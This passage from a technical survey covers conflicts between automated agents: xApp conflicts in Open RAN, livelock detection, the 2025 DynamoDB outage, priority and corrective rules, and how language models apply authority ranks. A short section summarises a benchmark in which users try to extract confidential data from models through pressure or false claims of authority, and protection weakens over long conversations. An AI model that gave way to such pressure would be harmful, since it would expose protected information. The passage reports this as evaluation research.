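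The improvement is large, but the test conditions were favourable. The "live network" was a simulation built from the same model as the twin, so the two differed only in the one value the researchers changed. The twin was perfectly accurate for the first ten steps, which gave the program a good setting to return to. The researchers also chose the error threshold of 1 by comparing five values on the same runs they used for evaluation. With a higher energy weight, monitoring helped little when the error was large, because the twin's mistake happened to push the power towards the best setting.

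Checking only the settings that the program uses has another weakness. After the program returns to its old setting, the twin may predict that setting well but still be wrong about the other 20. The average error then falls below 1, and the program starts relying on the inaccurate twin again.

### Assessing the impact afterwards

If a conflict gets past the rules and the rehearsal, the system can still notice the damage. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN*, describe how this works in Open RAN, a design for mobile networks in which control applications from different vendors can run side by side. The applications, called xApps, adjust settings such as transmit power, typically every 10 milliseconds to one second. Detection takes four steps:

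1. A monitor compares each performance measure, such as the rate of dropped calls, with its target.
2. If a measure misses its target, the monitor alerts a conflict detector.
3. The detector looks up which settings the applications have changed recently.
4. It consults tables of which applications use each setting, which measures each setting affects, and which application is responsible for each measure. From these it works out which applications are in conflict.

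The method detects a conflict only after performance has suffered, and it misses any harm too small to breach a target. It can also attribute a breach to the wrong application. Santos, Zolghadr and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict Detection in AI-RAN*, note that early systems attributed a breach to the most recent change. But a small change in power may not cause failed connections until seconds later, after other applications have made their own changes. In the slice example, the last event before the breach may be that one more session was admitted, even though the radio function's earlier cut caused most of the harm.

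The tables are also hard to fill in. Engineers know which settings an application controls, because it has to request access to them, but they often don't know which measures a setting affects. Some effects appear only under particular conditions. Santos and colleagues therefore learn the links from data. Their program scores the connection between each setting and each measure, keeps the strong connections, and searches the resulting graph for patterns that indicate a conflict.

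Linking settings to the measures they affect usually requires a threshold for how strong the effect must be. A low threshold includes links with little effect and causes false alarms, while a high one misses real conflicts. Researchers have usually chosen the threshold by hand, and a value that suits one network may not suit another. Santos and colleagues instead select the links from the data, assuming that only a few of the possible links are real. They tested their method on synthetic data with known conflicts, which can't show how well it works on a real network.

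Speed also matters, because the number of combinations to check grows quickly. Wadud and colleagues estimate that 20 applications adjusting five shared settings produce about 10,000 combinations in every control interval. In their simulations, trained models classified conflicts 3.2 times as fast as fixed rules, with almost no loss of accuracy.

### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

The O-RAN Alliance, which writes the specifications for Open RAN, sorts conflicts between control applications into direct, indirect and implicit ones. Wadud and colleagues find the official definitions unclear, especially the difference between the last two, and offer their own:

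| Type | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Two applications control the same setting | One raises a cell's transmit power and another lowers it |
| Indirect | One application changes a setting that affects a measure another application is responsible for | A coverage application tilts an antenna, and more calls drop, which a second application is supposed to prevent |
| Implicit | The setting has no known link to the measure it harms | One application moves users to a neighbouring cell while another lowers that cell's power to save energy |

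The types of conflict differ in how early a system can find them. It can find a direct conflict by comparing two commands before either takes effect. To find an indirect conflict, it also needs the table that links settings to measures. The link behind an implicit conflict is missing from that table, so the system usually finds the conflict through its effects. The classification depends on what engineers have written down, as with the hosting company's unrecorded limit of 45 machines. Once they add the missing link to the table, the implicit conflict becomes indirect.

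*Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference* (2025) uses a different definition. It calls a conflict implicit when one setting alters another setting, which in turn affects a measure. In its example, one application changes a cell's bandwidth, which changes how much capacity a second application can divide among slices. An engineer could know about that link in advance.

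Most studies of these conflicts use simulations, but Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN*, used a real 5G base station and five phones. One application divided the cell's capacity among three slices, starting with 34%, 33% and 33%. It took capacity from quiet slices and could give a busy one five extra percentage points. Three copies of a second application each guaranteed 40% of the cell to one phone, with one phone in each slice. In 17.1 minutes, the detector logged:

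- 147 direct conflicts, in which a phone's guarantee was larger than its slice's whole share
- 49 indirect conflicts, in which the guarantees added up to more than 100% of the cell
- 11 implicit conflicts, in which a slice's share changed at least four times within a set period.

The researchers had built the first two kinds of conflict into the experiment. No slice could have more than 39%, so a guarantee of 40% was always too large, and three such guarantees added up to 120%. Both conflicts could have been predicted before the run, like the one in the previous section between three agents that each reserve 40% of a link. The numbers therefore show that the detector works on real equipment, but not how often such conflicts occur in ordinary networks.

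The counts also depend on how the detector logs conflicts. Both conditions held all 69 times the guarantees were renewed, but the detector ignored repeats of the same conflict within 20 seconds. It also counted the 11 of 207 guarantee commands that the base station rejected, because it reads what the applications request, not what the network does. Sinha and colleagues did not measure whether the phones' users noticed any of the conflicts.

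### Detecting livelock

Checking for repeated changes to the same setting, as that experiment did to find implicit conflicts, is also a simple way to detect livelock. Livelock is hard to see from any one agent's log. Suppose demand in the cluster stays at 700 requests a second. The cost agent cuts the cluster to 60 machines, the latency agent raises it to 70, and the cost agent cuts it again. Each agent's log looks like progress, because the latency agent's shows one successful expansion after another and the cost agent's shows a series of savings.

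A monitor has to record the state of the shared system instead, and compare each new state with the earlier ones:

| Step | Action | Demand | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Latency agent adds machines | 700 | 70 |
| 2 | Cost agent removes machines | 700 | 60 |
| 3 | Latency agent adds machines | 700 | 70 |

Step 3 returns the system to the state it was in at step 1. If the record includes everything the agents respond to, and they always respond to the same state in the same way, a single repeated state proves that they will cycle forever. Real agents may remember earlier attempts or act partly at random, so it is better for a monitor to wait for several repeats before raising an alarm.

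A livelock detector should also count repeats only when demand has stayed the same between them. Otherwise, a cluster that grows every morning and shrinks every night would look like livelock. Sinha and colleagues are cautious about their 11 implicit conflicts because traffic that keeps crossing a threshold can make a slice's share go up and down even if the applications aren't interfering with each other.

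Wadud and colleagues cite sandbox tests in which two applications, one maximising throughput and the other saving energy, halved the network's throughput once their decisions began to oscillate.

Comparing states fails to detect a cycle if something trivial changes in every round, such as a timestamp or the wording of a document. Language-model agents that keep undoing each other's work on one codebase (covered in a later section) may never produce exactly the same text twice. *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications* (2025) distinguishes explicit cycles, in which a system repeats the same operations, from hidden ones, which use up resources without making progress or causing an error. Its method compares both the sequence of actions and their meaning, and it comes with 1,575 labelled runs for testing. But comparing meanings causes false alarms, because an agent that gradually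 improves a draft also produces a series of very similar texts.

### When a check goes out of date

A check can give the right answer and still fail to prevent a conflict, because the system may change between the check and the action. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how an out-of-date check led to a major outage of DynamoDB, Amazon's database service, in the Northern Virginia region in October 2025.

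DynamoDB relies on DNS, the directory that translates names into network addresses. One program, the Planner, regularly draws up new plans for which addresses to list. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. They run independently in separate data-centre zones so that one can fail without stopping the others. On the night of 19 October, two of them got in each other's way:

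1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, which was true at the time. It then met unusually long delays as it worked through the list of endpoints (the names that customers connect to).
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them to every endpoint.
3. The first Enactor reached the main endpoint for the region and replaced the new plan with its old one. It did not repeat its check.
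4. The second Enactor began its usual clean-up and deleted plans much older than its own. One of these was the plan that the first Enactor had just put into effect, so the main endpoint lost all its addresses.

New connections to DynamoDB in the region began to fail at 11:48 pm. The deletion also prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. They identified the cause within 50 minutes and had restored all the DNS information by 2:25 am.

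The two Enactors had the same goal, so this was poor coordination rather than a goal conflict. But a check for goal conflicts can go out of date in the same way. Suppose the latency agent requests 60 machines and a checker approves the request because it is within the cost agent's cap. If the cost agent then lowers the cap to 45 before the machines start, the approval is no longer valid.

One remedy is to give every plan a version number and have the directory refuse any plan older than the current one. The comparison and the update have to be a single, indivisible step. The Enactors already compared the age of their plans and made each update as a transaction, which either happens completely or not at all. This failed because they made the comparison long before the transaction. Version numbers lead to wasted work, since an agent whose plan is refused has to start again. A slow agent may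 never finish because faster agents keep updating the directory first.

A lock prevents other agents from making changes while one agent checks and acts. The others have to wait, and the wait may be long if the agent with the lock crashes. Engineers usually let locks expire for this reason, but a slow agent may carry on after its lock expires, so the system still needs version numbers to stop it. Locks would also have made the three Enactors depend on one another, and the system had three so that they would be independent.

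The system can also repeat the check when the action takes effect. Unlike a version number on the agent's own plan, this catches changes elsewhere, such as the lower cap. However, it delays every action and works only if the check is fast. Repeating a ten-second rehearsal on a digital twin leaves another ten seconds in which the system can change. A practical compromise is to rehearse early and repeat only the simple checks at the end.

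Deletions need a check as well. If the second Enactor had checked whether any endpoint was still using the old plan before deleting it, the main endpoint would have had outdated addresses instead of none. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide. It promised to fix the fault and add protections against incorrect plans before switching them on again.

Later that morning, the outage produced an oscillation with the same cause as the slice example. AWS was putting new servers into service before they had received their network configuration, so health checks failed on healthy equipment. The system removed this equipment from the directory, then put it back when the next check succeeded. The changing results also overloaded the health-check system. Customers began to see more connection errors at 5:30 am, but AWS's monitoring did not detect the problem until 6:52, and engineers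 stopped the automatic removals at 9:36.

### The TM Forum demonstration

Telecom companies have tried to combine several of these methods. In 2026, the industry association TM Forum presented the second phase of *Conflict management in intent-based networks*, a demonstration project whose members include Ericsson, AWS, Red Hat and several network operators. The first phase settled conflicts by a fixed hierarchy, while the second aimed to consider the situation and the business value of each service.

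Red Hat describes a scenario in Stockholm in which a broadcaster requests a network slice for live 4K video on a network that emergency services also use. In TelecomTV's *Red Hat and Ericsson tackle conflict in multivendor autonomous networks*, an interview with two participants, the new customer is a robotics company. In both versions, the system compares the new request with its existing commitments, stored in a knowledge graph (a database of things and the relations between them). If it can't meet the request, it can offer an alternative that it can deliver.

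Similarly, the project's control applications submit their proposed actions to a central coordination agent, which checks them against current commitments and business rules. If an action would slow down the emergency services' connection, the system blocks it before it reaches the network. Only one entity at a time may change a given setting.

That last rule works like a lock on each setting and should prevent direct conflicts, in which applications overwrite each other's values. It doesn't prevent applications from interfering through different settings, which the system can catch only if its knowledge graph includes the relevant link. The project demonstrated that applications from different vendors can share one checking process, which is useful because vendors usually keep their applications' logic secret. Red Hat's account includes no figures for missed conflicts, false alarms or response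 times, so it is hard to judge how well the system would perform in a busy network.

### False alarms and delay

A detected conflict does not always need a response. If demand in the cluster rises to 700 for a few seconds and falls back to 500, the conflict may end before a new machine starts. Reacting to every brief conflict wastes effort and may stop an agent from doing something useful, but waiting too long harms users.

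Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN*, propose deciding according to how certain the harm is. In their example, a coverage application wants to raise a cell's power by 1 dB and an energy-saving application wants to lower it by 1 dB. The operator requires that the weakest signal stay at or above −95 dBm. A program predicts the signal at the next step and allows for an error of 3.36 dB in either direction, a margin taken from its mistakes in earlier runs. There are three possible responses:

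- If the predicted signal is at least −91.64 dBm, the program lets both actions go ahead, because the signal should be strong enough even if the prediction is 3.36 dB too high.
- If it is below −98.36 dBm, the program intervenes at once.
- If it is in between, the program holds back the power cut and waits half a second for the next measurement. After a fixed number of such delays, it intervenes anyway.

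In a simulation with 13 base stations and 117 devices, this reduced unnecessary interventions by 30%. The operator can choose the margin so that, for example, errors exceed it no more than 5% of the time. That guarantee holds only if future errors resemble past ones, so a change in the network can invalidate the margin, just as drift can make a digital twin unreliable.

Smoothing the measurements also reduces false alarms, at the price of a delay. For the running average that Almohammedi and colleagues use, the delay can be calculated. If the error suddenly jumps from zero to a constant value m, the alarm threshold is τ, and the old average has weight β, then the number of steps until the alarm is

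ln(1 − τ/m) / ln β, rounded up.

With their values of τ = 1 and β = 0.7, an error of 2 sets off the alarm after two steps, and an error of 1.1 sets it off after seven. An error that stays at 0.9 never sets it off. Raising β to 0.9 makes the average steadier, but an error of 2 then takes seven steps to set off the alarm.

Averaging over too long a period can hide a conflict. Suppose the donor slice in Janz and colleagues' example has a latency target of 10 milliseconds. Its latency is normally 5 milliseconds but rises to 20 for one minute while the transport function catches up. A monitor that reports five-minute averages will show 8 milliseconds, which is within the target, so no alarm will go off.

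Even a timely alarm is of little use if the system doesn't respond to it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs of systems of several language-model agents, with faults of many kinds besides goal conflicts. In most of the runs, the record already contained evidence that could have stopped the failure, but it wasn't used. The systems detected a fault in about a third of the runs but never removed the incorrect state it had left behind. The sample exaggerates the problem, since a system that detected and repaired a fault would probably have succeeded and so been excluded.

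## Priority rules and corrective rules

Once a conflict between the latency goal and the cap has been detected, the simplest way to decide how many machines the cluster should run is to follow a priority rule. The owners agree on this rule in advance, and it determines which goal prevails. Lupu and Sloman point out that precedence between policies also spares an administrator from rewriting a policy, or moving objects out of its scope, every time it conflicts with another.

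### Five ways to rank two goals

The most direct method is an explicit rank. The owners put all the goals in a list, and the goal nearer the top prevails.

Another common rule puts prohibitions above permissions. For goals, this means a goal to avoid something prevails over a goal to bring it about. Cedar, the access language described earlier, works this way. Dong, Russello and Dulay (2008), in *Flexible Resolution of Authorisation Conflicts in Distributed Systems*, suggest that military systems would require this rule, while the opposite may suit open systems better. According to *Precedence*, a slide from Imperial College London, prohibitions have to come first if administrators want to revoke access rights. Otherwise, an administrator who wanted to stop an agent from restarting servers would have to find every policy that allows this. The drawback is that the rule allows no exceptions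 to a prohibition.

Exceptions are possible if the more specific goal prevails over the more general one, which the same slide calls possibly more intuitive in many situations. Dong and colleagues describe how Ponder2, a policy system, measures specificity. It arranges people and equipment in a hierarchy of groups and counts the steps from the person and from the equipment to the groups that a policy names. In their example, a PhD student sends a job to a colour printer:

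| Policy | Steps from student | Steps from printer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department members may use any printer | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Students may not use colour printers | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| PhD students may use colour printers | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The lowest total prevails, so the student can print. If prohibitions took precedence, the policy on students would block the job. In the full example, the student and the printer each belong to two branches of the hierarchy, which gives four routes between them. Ponder2 allows the job only if all four routes allow it.

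When steps are counted this way, adding a level to the hierarchy can change which of two policies prevails, even though neither policy has changed. This can happen if the policies overlap but neither falls entirely within the other. Ponder2 also lets an administrator mark a policy as "final". A final policy overrides all ordinary ones, and among final policies the most general prevails, so a department can impose a rule that its subgroups can't make exceptions to.

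A fourth rule gives priority to the newer goal. This makes sense if the same person wrote both goals, since a budget holder who lowers a cap from 60 machines to 45 presumably wants 45. If the goals have different owners, the rule favours whoever wrote last, and the other owner can regain the advantage by resubmitting their goal.

The fifth rule gives priority to the goal set by the person with more authority. It requires a reliable way to identify that person and a decision about what their authority covers. For example, a finance director outranks a website manager on spending, but perhaps not on how fast pages should load.

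### Two rules applied to the cluster

Suppose the finance director set the cap of 60 machines for every cluster in the company, and the website's manager later set the latency goal for this cluster alone. Demand then reaches 700 requests a second.

If priority goes by authority, the cap prevails, so the cluster runs 60 machines and 100 requests a second have to wait. If it goes by specificity, the latency goal prevails, and the company pays for ten more machines than the finance director allowed.

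Both answers are defensible. The latency goal could be a legitimate exception for an important website, or the cap could be a limit that the manager has no right to exceed. The two goals don't show which the company intended, so the company has to choose the priority rule as well as the goals.

### How combined rules can produce a cycle

A single rule may not resolve every conflict. Dong and colleagues give the example of a system that marks some policies as strong and others as weak, where two strong policies can still conflict. The usual solution is to add a second rule for the cases the first leaves open, but this can cause a new problem.

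Suppose a company has three goals for the size of its clusters:

| Goal | Applies to | Required machines | Set in |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Clusters in Dublin | 70 | January |
| B | Clusters in Europe | 60 | June |
| C | Clusters that process payments | 50 | March |

All three apply to a cluster in Dublin that processes payments. The company's rule is that the more specific goal prevails, and that if neither is more specific, the newer one does. Dublin is in Europe, so A is more specific than B. C is comparable with neither, because some payment clusters are outside Europe and some clusters in Dublin don't process payments. The results are:

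- A beats B because it is more specific.
- B beats C because it is newer.
- C beats A because it is newer.

Every goal loses to one of the others. If a program compares two goals and then compares the winner with the third, the result depends on which two it compares first. Starting with A and B leads to C and 50 machines, starting with B and C leads to A and 70, and starting with A and C leads to B and 60. If three agents each enforce one of the goals and apply the rule whenever they find a setting that conflicts with their own, the cluster can go into livelock, cycling from 70 machines to 50 to 60 and back to 70.

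Recency alone would have chosen B. The cycle arises because specificity ranks only one of the three pairs, and recency ranks the other two inconsistently with the first.

The logic that Dong and colleagues use rules out such cycles. It requires that no policy outrank itself, and that if A outranks B and B outranks C, A also outranks C. In the example, A would then outrank C while C outranks A, so A would outrank itself. A program can check for cycles before the agents run. The logic allows some pairs of policies to remain unranked, though, and if two such policies conflict, the system draws neither conclusion.

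Another way to avoid cycles is to use Ponder2's step counts and let recency decide only between equal totals, since any two totals can be compared. But this means ranking "clusters in Dublin" against "clusters that process payments", and the result may reflect only how someone drew the hierarchy.

One explicit total order, in which every goal has its own place in a single list, avoids both cycles and gaps. A cycle would require a goal to be higher in the list than itself. In any group of conflicting goals, one is nearest the top, and a program will find the same one whichever pair it compares first. (If the owners allow goals to share a place, they also need a tie-breaker, which the next section covers.)

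The difficulty is in maintaining the list. A list of 1,000 goals determines which goal takes priority in each of 499,500 pairs, including many that nobody has thought about. Adding a goal takes only about ten comparisons if its owner starts in the middle and halves the remaining range each time. But each comparison may involve goals from different departments, and somebody needs the authority to rank one department's goal above another's.

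Giving each goal a priority number doesn't make this easier. Charalambides and colleagues cite work on an IBM policy platform, whose developers found that users have great difficulty assigning meaningful numbers and may choose arbitrary ones. The developers therefore asked users only how a new policy's priority compared with those of existing policies, and had a program assign the numbers and adjust the others.

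A fixed order also applies regardless of how much is at stake. If latency outranks cost, it does so both at 700 requests a second, when the website needs ten machines above the cap, and at 7,000, when it needs 640 above the cap.

### Corrective rules

Charalambides and colleagues object that precedence sometimes can't be established and is often too inflexible, because the right response may be an action that neither policy prescribes. In their example, a bundle of network traffic has a rate of 90 megabits a second and a ceiling of 100. An alarm triggers a policy that would raise the rate by 20%, to 108.

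If the request takes priority, the rate exceeds the ceiling. Other researchers had earlier proposed stopping a policy from firing if its result would break a limit. That leaves the rate at 90, even though the bundle needs more capacity and could have another 10 megabits. Charalambides and colleagues instead use a corrective rule, which sets the rate to the highest permitted value, 100. The test in the previous section used the corresponding rule for rates that fall too low.

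A corrective rule has the same form as an ordinary policy, except that its trigger is a detected conflict instead of a network event. It works in three steps:

1. The detector reports the type of conflict, the two policies, the bundle and the limit.
2. The system looks up the corrective rule for that type of conflict.
3. The rule takes the limit from the report and sets the bundle's rate to it.

One rule covers every bundle and every ceiling because the limit comes from the report. An expert still has to write a rule for each type of conflict, and Charalambides and colleagues concede that this makes their method less automated than precedence.

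They present corrective rules as an alternative to ranking policies, but this rule contains a ranking. They call the ceiling the "strong" value, meaning it prevails over the request. The corrective rule also requires the system to get as close to the losing goal as the winning one allows. This works well here because one module sets limits for the other. It doesn't help with their static conflict between two quality levels, where neither value limits the other.

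Suppose the cluster is running 50 machines when demand jumps from 500 to 700 requests a second, and the latency agent asks for 70 machines. If the system refuses, the cluster stays at 50 machines and 200 requests a second have to wait. A corrective rule that lowers the number to the cap of 60 halves the shortfall to 100. The latency agent still misses its goal, and it may keep asking for 70 machines unless the system tells it about the cap.

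Going to the limit makes sense only if partial success is worth something. Suppose a job can't start with fewer than 70 machines because it needs all its data in memory. Giving it 60 would cost money and achieve nothing, so refusing would be better.

### Refusing, sequencing, partitioning and rolling back

Refusal is simple and safe as long as the agent has something else it can do. Myers and Morley (2002), in *Resolving Conflicts in Agent Guidance*, describe a case where it doesn't. In their simulated disaster-relief operation, each agent controls a truck or a helicopter and can carry out only one task at a time. A supervisor tells the agents to take on any medical emergency that affects more than five people. If an emergency arises when every vehicle is busy, the agents can't take it on, but the instruction forbids them to ignore it, so a system that only removes forbidden options leaves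 them with none.

An agent can free a vehicle by postponing the vehicle's current task, cancelling it, or in principle carrying it out with a different vehicle. Postponing is a form of sequencing, in which agents take turns with a resource that they can't use at the same time. In the simulation, an agent interrupts a task only if the new one has at least as high a priority and the old one isn't nearly finished. Sequencing won't help the cluster if visitors want their pages now, but it would help if some of the 70 machines were producing reports that could wait until night.

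Partitioning gives each agent a share of the resource. The planning module that Charalambides and colleagues describe can reduce excessive bandwidth allocations by equal amounts or in proportion to their size. Suppose three agents ask for 60%, 40% and 20% of a link, or 120% in total. Equal cuts leave them with about 53%, 33% and 13%, while proportional cuts leave about 50%, 33% and 17%. With equal cuts, the agent with the smallest request loses the largest fraction of what it asked for, a third. Neither method resolves the conflict if the agents need their full amounts.

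Rolling back means returning the system to an earlier state in which the goals were compatible. This is easy for a setting, such as a transmission rate, but Myers and Morley argue that it doesn't work for agents whose actions permanently change the world. If a truck has already picked up emergency supplies when its task is cancelled, restoring an old record won't put them back in the warehouse. The agent needs to take further action to reach a safe state, for example by taking the supplies to a local depot where another agent can collect them.

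Such recovery plans are hard to write in general, because the right action can depend on how far along the task is and what else is going on. Myers and Morley were able to write theirs by hand because each task had fewer than five subtasks and the tasks didn't affect one another.

### How well language models apply ranks

Every method so far assumes that the system applies its rules correctly, which isn't guaranteed if a language model does the ranking. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on Muses-Bench, a set of tasks in which one model serves several users with different levels of authority, from 1 for an intern to 9 or 10 for a chief executive.

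One test had 304 scenarios with 2 to 10 users each. The model had to list which requests it would accept, following the more senior user in a conflict and keeping to an overall objective. For example, a chief executive orders a halt to work on a new model, while an engineer wants to continue and post updates on a personal blog. Answers were scored with F1, which falls when the model accepts a request it should refuse or refuses one it should accept.

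In a second test, with 1,298 scenarios, the model had to write the replies. Its prompt included a rule to give priority to the user with higher authority in a conflict and otherwise to satisfy everyone. Programs then checked whether the replies met requirements such as a maximum of 100 words or a minimum of 500.

| Model | Choosing requests (F1) | Carrying them out (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 |
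| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 96.9 | 93.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 94.5 | 87.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-IT | 83.8 | 57.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.1 | 87.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.8 | 29.8 |

The best models choose well, but newer models aren't always better. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 94.5 on choosing requests, while its successor, GPT-5.2, scored 57.1. GPT-5.2 accepted fewer than half of the requests it should have, and found the complete correct set in 11% of scenarios. A company that relies on a model to apply its priority rules should therefore retest after every upgrade.

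Even a model with a high score can make many errors. Gemini-3-Pro failed to carry out a requirement from the most senior user in 40 of the 368 scenarios with conflicts, or about one in nine. Claude-Sonnet-4.5 failed in 121 and GPT-5.2 in 95.

Most models were less accurate when users' requests conflicted than when they were compatible. GPT-5.6-Sol fell from 94.2 to 86.8, and Claude-Haiku-4.5 from 86 to 62. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the conflicts, but their control experiment suggests that the conflicts explain only part of it. They gave four models the most senior user's request alone, so that there was nothing to rank. Qwen3-30B improved by 11 points and GPT-4o-mini by about 6, but GPT-5.2 hardly changed and Claude-Sonnet-4.5 did 7 points worse. For those last two models, the requests themselves may have been harder to carry out in the conflicting scenarios.

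Job titles can also mislead a model. In another experiment, the prompt stated that authority came from ownership of the task, and usually gave the highest level of authority to a junior employee or an intern. Accuracy fell by 6.7 points for Claude-Sonnet-4.5, apparently because it still gave some weight to seniority, and changed by less than one point for the other three models. Seniority is often the wrong criterion for authority. Yang and colleagues recommend deriving authority from an explicit policy on matters such as ownership and delegation, and letting users contest the result.

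### A smart home in which safety always wins

One way to limit the damage from a model's errors is to take the most important decisions away from it. Rangila, Siriweera and colleagues (2026), in *S5-SHB Agent*, describe a smart-home system with ten agents, including agents for safety, health, security, energy and indoor climate. When two or more send different commands to the same device, the system goes through four stages:

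1. If one of the commands comes from the safety agent, that command wins.
2. Otherwise, a language model chooses, taking into account the sensor readings, the residents' preferences and the agents' priorities.
3. If the language model fails, the system picks the agent with the best score, which combines its record and its priority.
4. As a last resort, the agent with the highest fixed priority wins.

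The score in the third stage is

S = 0.6 × a × (1 − 0.5c) + 0.4 × p,

where a is the share of the agent's past decisions that the system accepted, c is the share that led to conflicts, and p is its priority. Suppose the energy agent (p = 0.6) wants the heating off and the climate agent (p = 0.5) wants it on. If the energy agent has a = 0.9 and c = 0.4, it scores 0.67. If the climate agent has a = 1 and c = 0.1, it scores 0.77 and the heating stays on. In the fourth stage, the energy agent would win because of its higher priority. The same conflict can therefore end differently depending on which parts of the system happen to be working. That is tolerable for heating, but would not be for a gas leak.

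The safety stage avoids this because it checks which agent sent the command, not how high that agent's priority is. Residents can use a slider to raise the security agent's priority to 1.0, the same as the safety agent's. The safety agent still wins if the two disagree over whether to unlock a door during a fire, whereas they would tie in a system that compared only priorities.

Firmware below the agents provides further protection by responding to smoke, gas or flooding without waiting for a language model. This saves time in an emergency, because the agents run only every 20 seconds, and the firmware still works if the models are unavailable.

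The guarantee that the safety agent wins applies only when it sends a command and another agent targets the same device. If the safety agent fails to recognise a danger, it sends no command and the guarantee does not apply. If it opens a window to let out gas while the climate agent switches on a heater, the commands go to different devices and the four stages never begin. The safety agent also wins when it raises a false alarm, even if other agents correctly object.

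Rangila and colleagues tested the system only in simulation. They report that it resolved all conflicts between agents and preserved the safety agent's decisions, but they don't say how many conflicts each stage resolved or assess whether the language model made good choices.

### Rules in code and rules in a prompt

The smart home uses both kinds of rule. Code gives the safety agent's commands priority. Prompts limit the other agents' roles, but every agent has permission to control every device. The energy agent is supposed to manage power use, but if it misreads its prompt and tries to switch off a security camera, the permission system won't stop it.

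A more detailed prompt doesn't reliably solve this problem. Yang and colleagues gave four models a register of verified users, roles and authority levels, along with a procedure for resolving conflicts. Accuracy rose from 60.2 to 67.5 for Qwen3-30B but fell from 73.7 to 68.0 for Claude-Sonnet-4.5. The changes for GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o-mini were small enough to be due to chance.

Yang and colleagues also tried a filter program that passed only the most senior users' requests to the model. This raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 49.5 to 64.8, but Qwen3-30B's fell from 60.3 to 55.2. The drop may be due to chance, though they suggest that the missing requests can contain useful context. The filter removed junior users' requests even when they were compatible with everyone else's, so a practical version would have to find the conflicts first.

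Rules in a prompt can also weaken during a long conversation. In another part of Muses-Bench, the model had to share confidential information only with users on a list, while others tried to get it by pressure or false claims of authority. Claude-Sonnet-5's score for protecting the information fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 99.9, but it gave authorised users what they asked for only about 60% of the time. A program that checks verified names against a list would give authorised users access and refuse everyone else in every round.

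The idea of putting such checks outside the agent is much older than language models. *Policy Conflict Analysis in Distributed System Management* (Moffett and Sloman, 1994) describes a "reference monitor" that intercepts every action an agent starts and allows it only if the policies authorise it. The agent can't change the decision by arguing, because the monitor checks the action and not the agent's reasons for it. For the cluster, the monitor could be a few lines of code that reject any request for more than 60 machines.

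A program can compare two ranks without error, but it can't easily determine whether "keep the site pleasant to use" conflicts with "avoid unnecessary spending". A reasonable approach is to have a language model interpret the goals and identify possible conflicts, and a program look up the ranks and enforce the result. This prevents the model from overriding the ranks, though it can still miss a conflict.

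Rules in code are also easy to overlook. Moffett and Sloman warn that a new release of the software may change a policy without anyone realising, and recommend keeping an explicit statement of the policy as well. If the finance director's cap exists only as the number 60 in a program, a developer may mistake it for a technical setting and raise it.

A monitor that only blocks actions can enforce the cap but not the latency goal. To enforce a goal that requires action, the system needs code that can act, such as a corrective rule that adds machines when there are too few to meet demand.

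## Tie-breakers between equal claims

Priority rules can't settle a conflict between two goals of the same rank. Suppose the cluster now serves two websites, a shop and a support site, each with its own latency agent, and the company ranks the two agents' goals equally. Only 10 more machines fit under the cap. Each site needs all 10 to meet its target, so splitting them would leave both targets unmet.

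A tie-breaker for such cases has to meet three requirements:

1. It always returns exactly one winner.
2. Every agent that applies it to the same inputs gets the same answer. If the shop's agent concludes that the shop wins and the support agent concludes the opposite, both will take the machines.
3. It doesn't depend on reports that an agent can inflate. If the machines went to whichever agent reported the greater urgency, both would have a reason to report the maximum, and they would be tied again.

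Fairness is not on the list. A rule can meet all three requirements and still make the same agent lose every time.

### Why something has to differ

Two copies of a deterministic program will always act the same way if they receive the same information. If one claims a shared machine, so does the other. Both detect the conflict, back off and try again, but their memories remain identical after every round, so the conflict repeats. Better reasoning doesn't help, because both copies reach the same conclusion. To break the tie, the agents need something that differs between them, such as an identifier, a timestamp or a random draw.

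Copies of one language model can behave very similarly, even though their output usually has some randomness. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents came online at the same time to build a game together. Eighteen of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the code repository) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

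An identifier is useful only with a rule for applying it. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model collect eight balls without communicating. A ball counted only if exactly one agent chose it. With the models' randomness switched off, the pair never finished, even when one agent was labelled "Leader" and the other "Follower", because the labels didn't determine which agent should take which balls. The researchers then prompted each agent to work out a division of labour from the scene and use its label to find its own share. Across three versions of the task, with some randomness, pairs given this prompt succeeded in 99.3% of episodes, compared with 40.7% for a standard prompt.

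*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) found the same problem in the "dining philosophers", a classic resource-sharing puzzle. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left, nobody can eat. When all five acted simultaneously, groups of GPT-5.2 agents deadlocked in 25% of episodes and groups of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents in 90%. Agents choosing moves at random deadlocked in only 13%.

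Two changes to the prompt each eliminated deadlock for Gemini in 20 episodes. One was an instruction for even-numbered agents to take the right fork first and odd-numbered agents the left. The other was an instruction for agents to vary their timing by sometimes waiting a turn or two. A single round of messages before each move made almost no difference, but three rounds also eliminated deadlock.

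### How long a random choice takes

Suppose the two latency agents have no identifiers, and each claims the machines with probability one half. Four outcomes are equally likely: both claim, neither does, only the shop's agent does, or only the support agent does. The last two settle the matter, so a round succeeds half the time. If E is the expected number of rounds, then

E = 1 + ½E, so E = 2.

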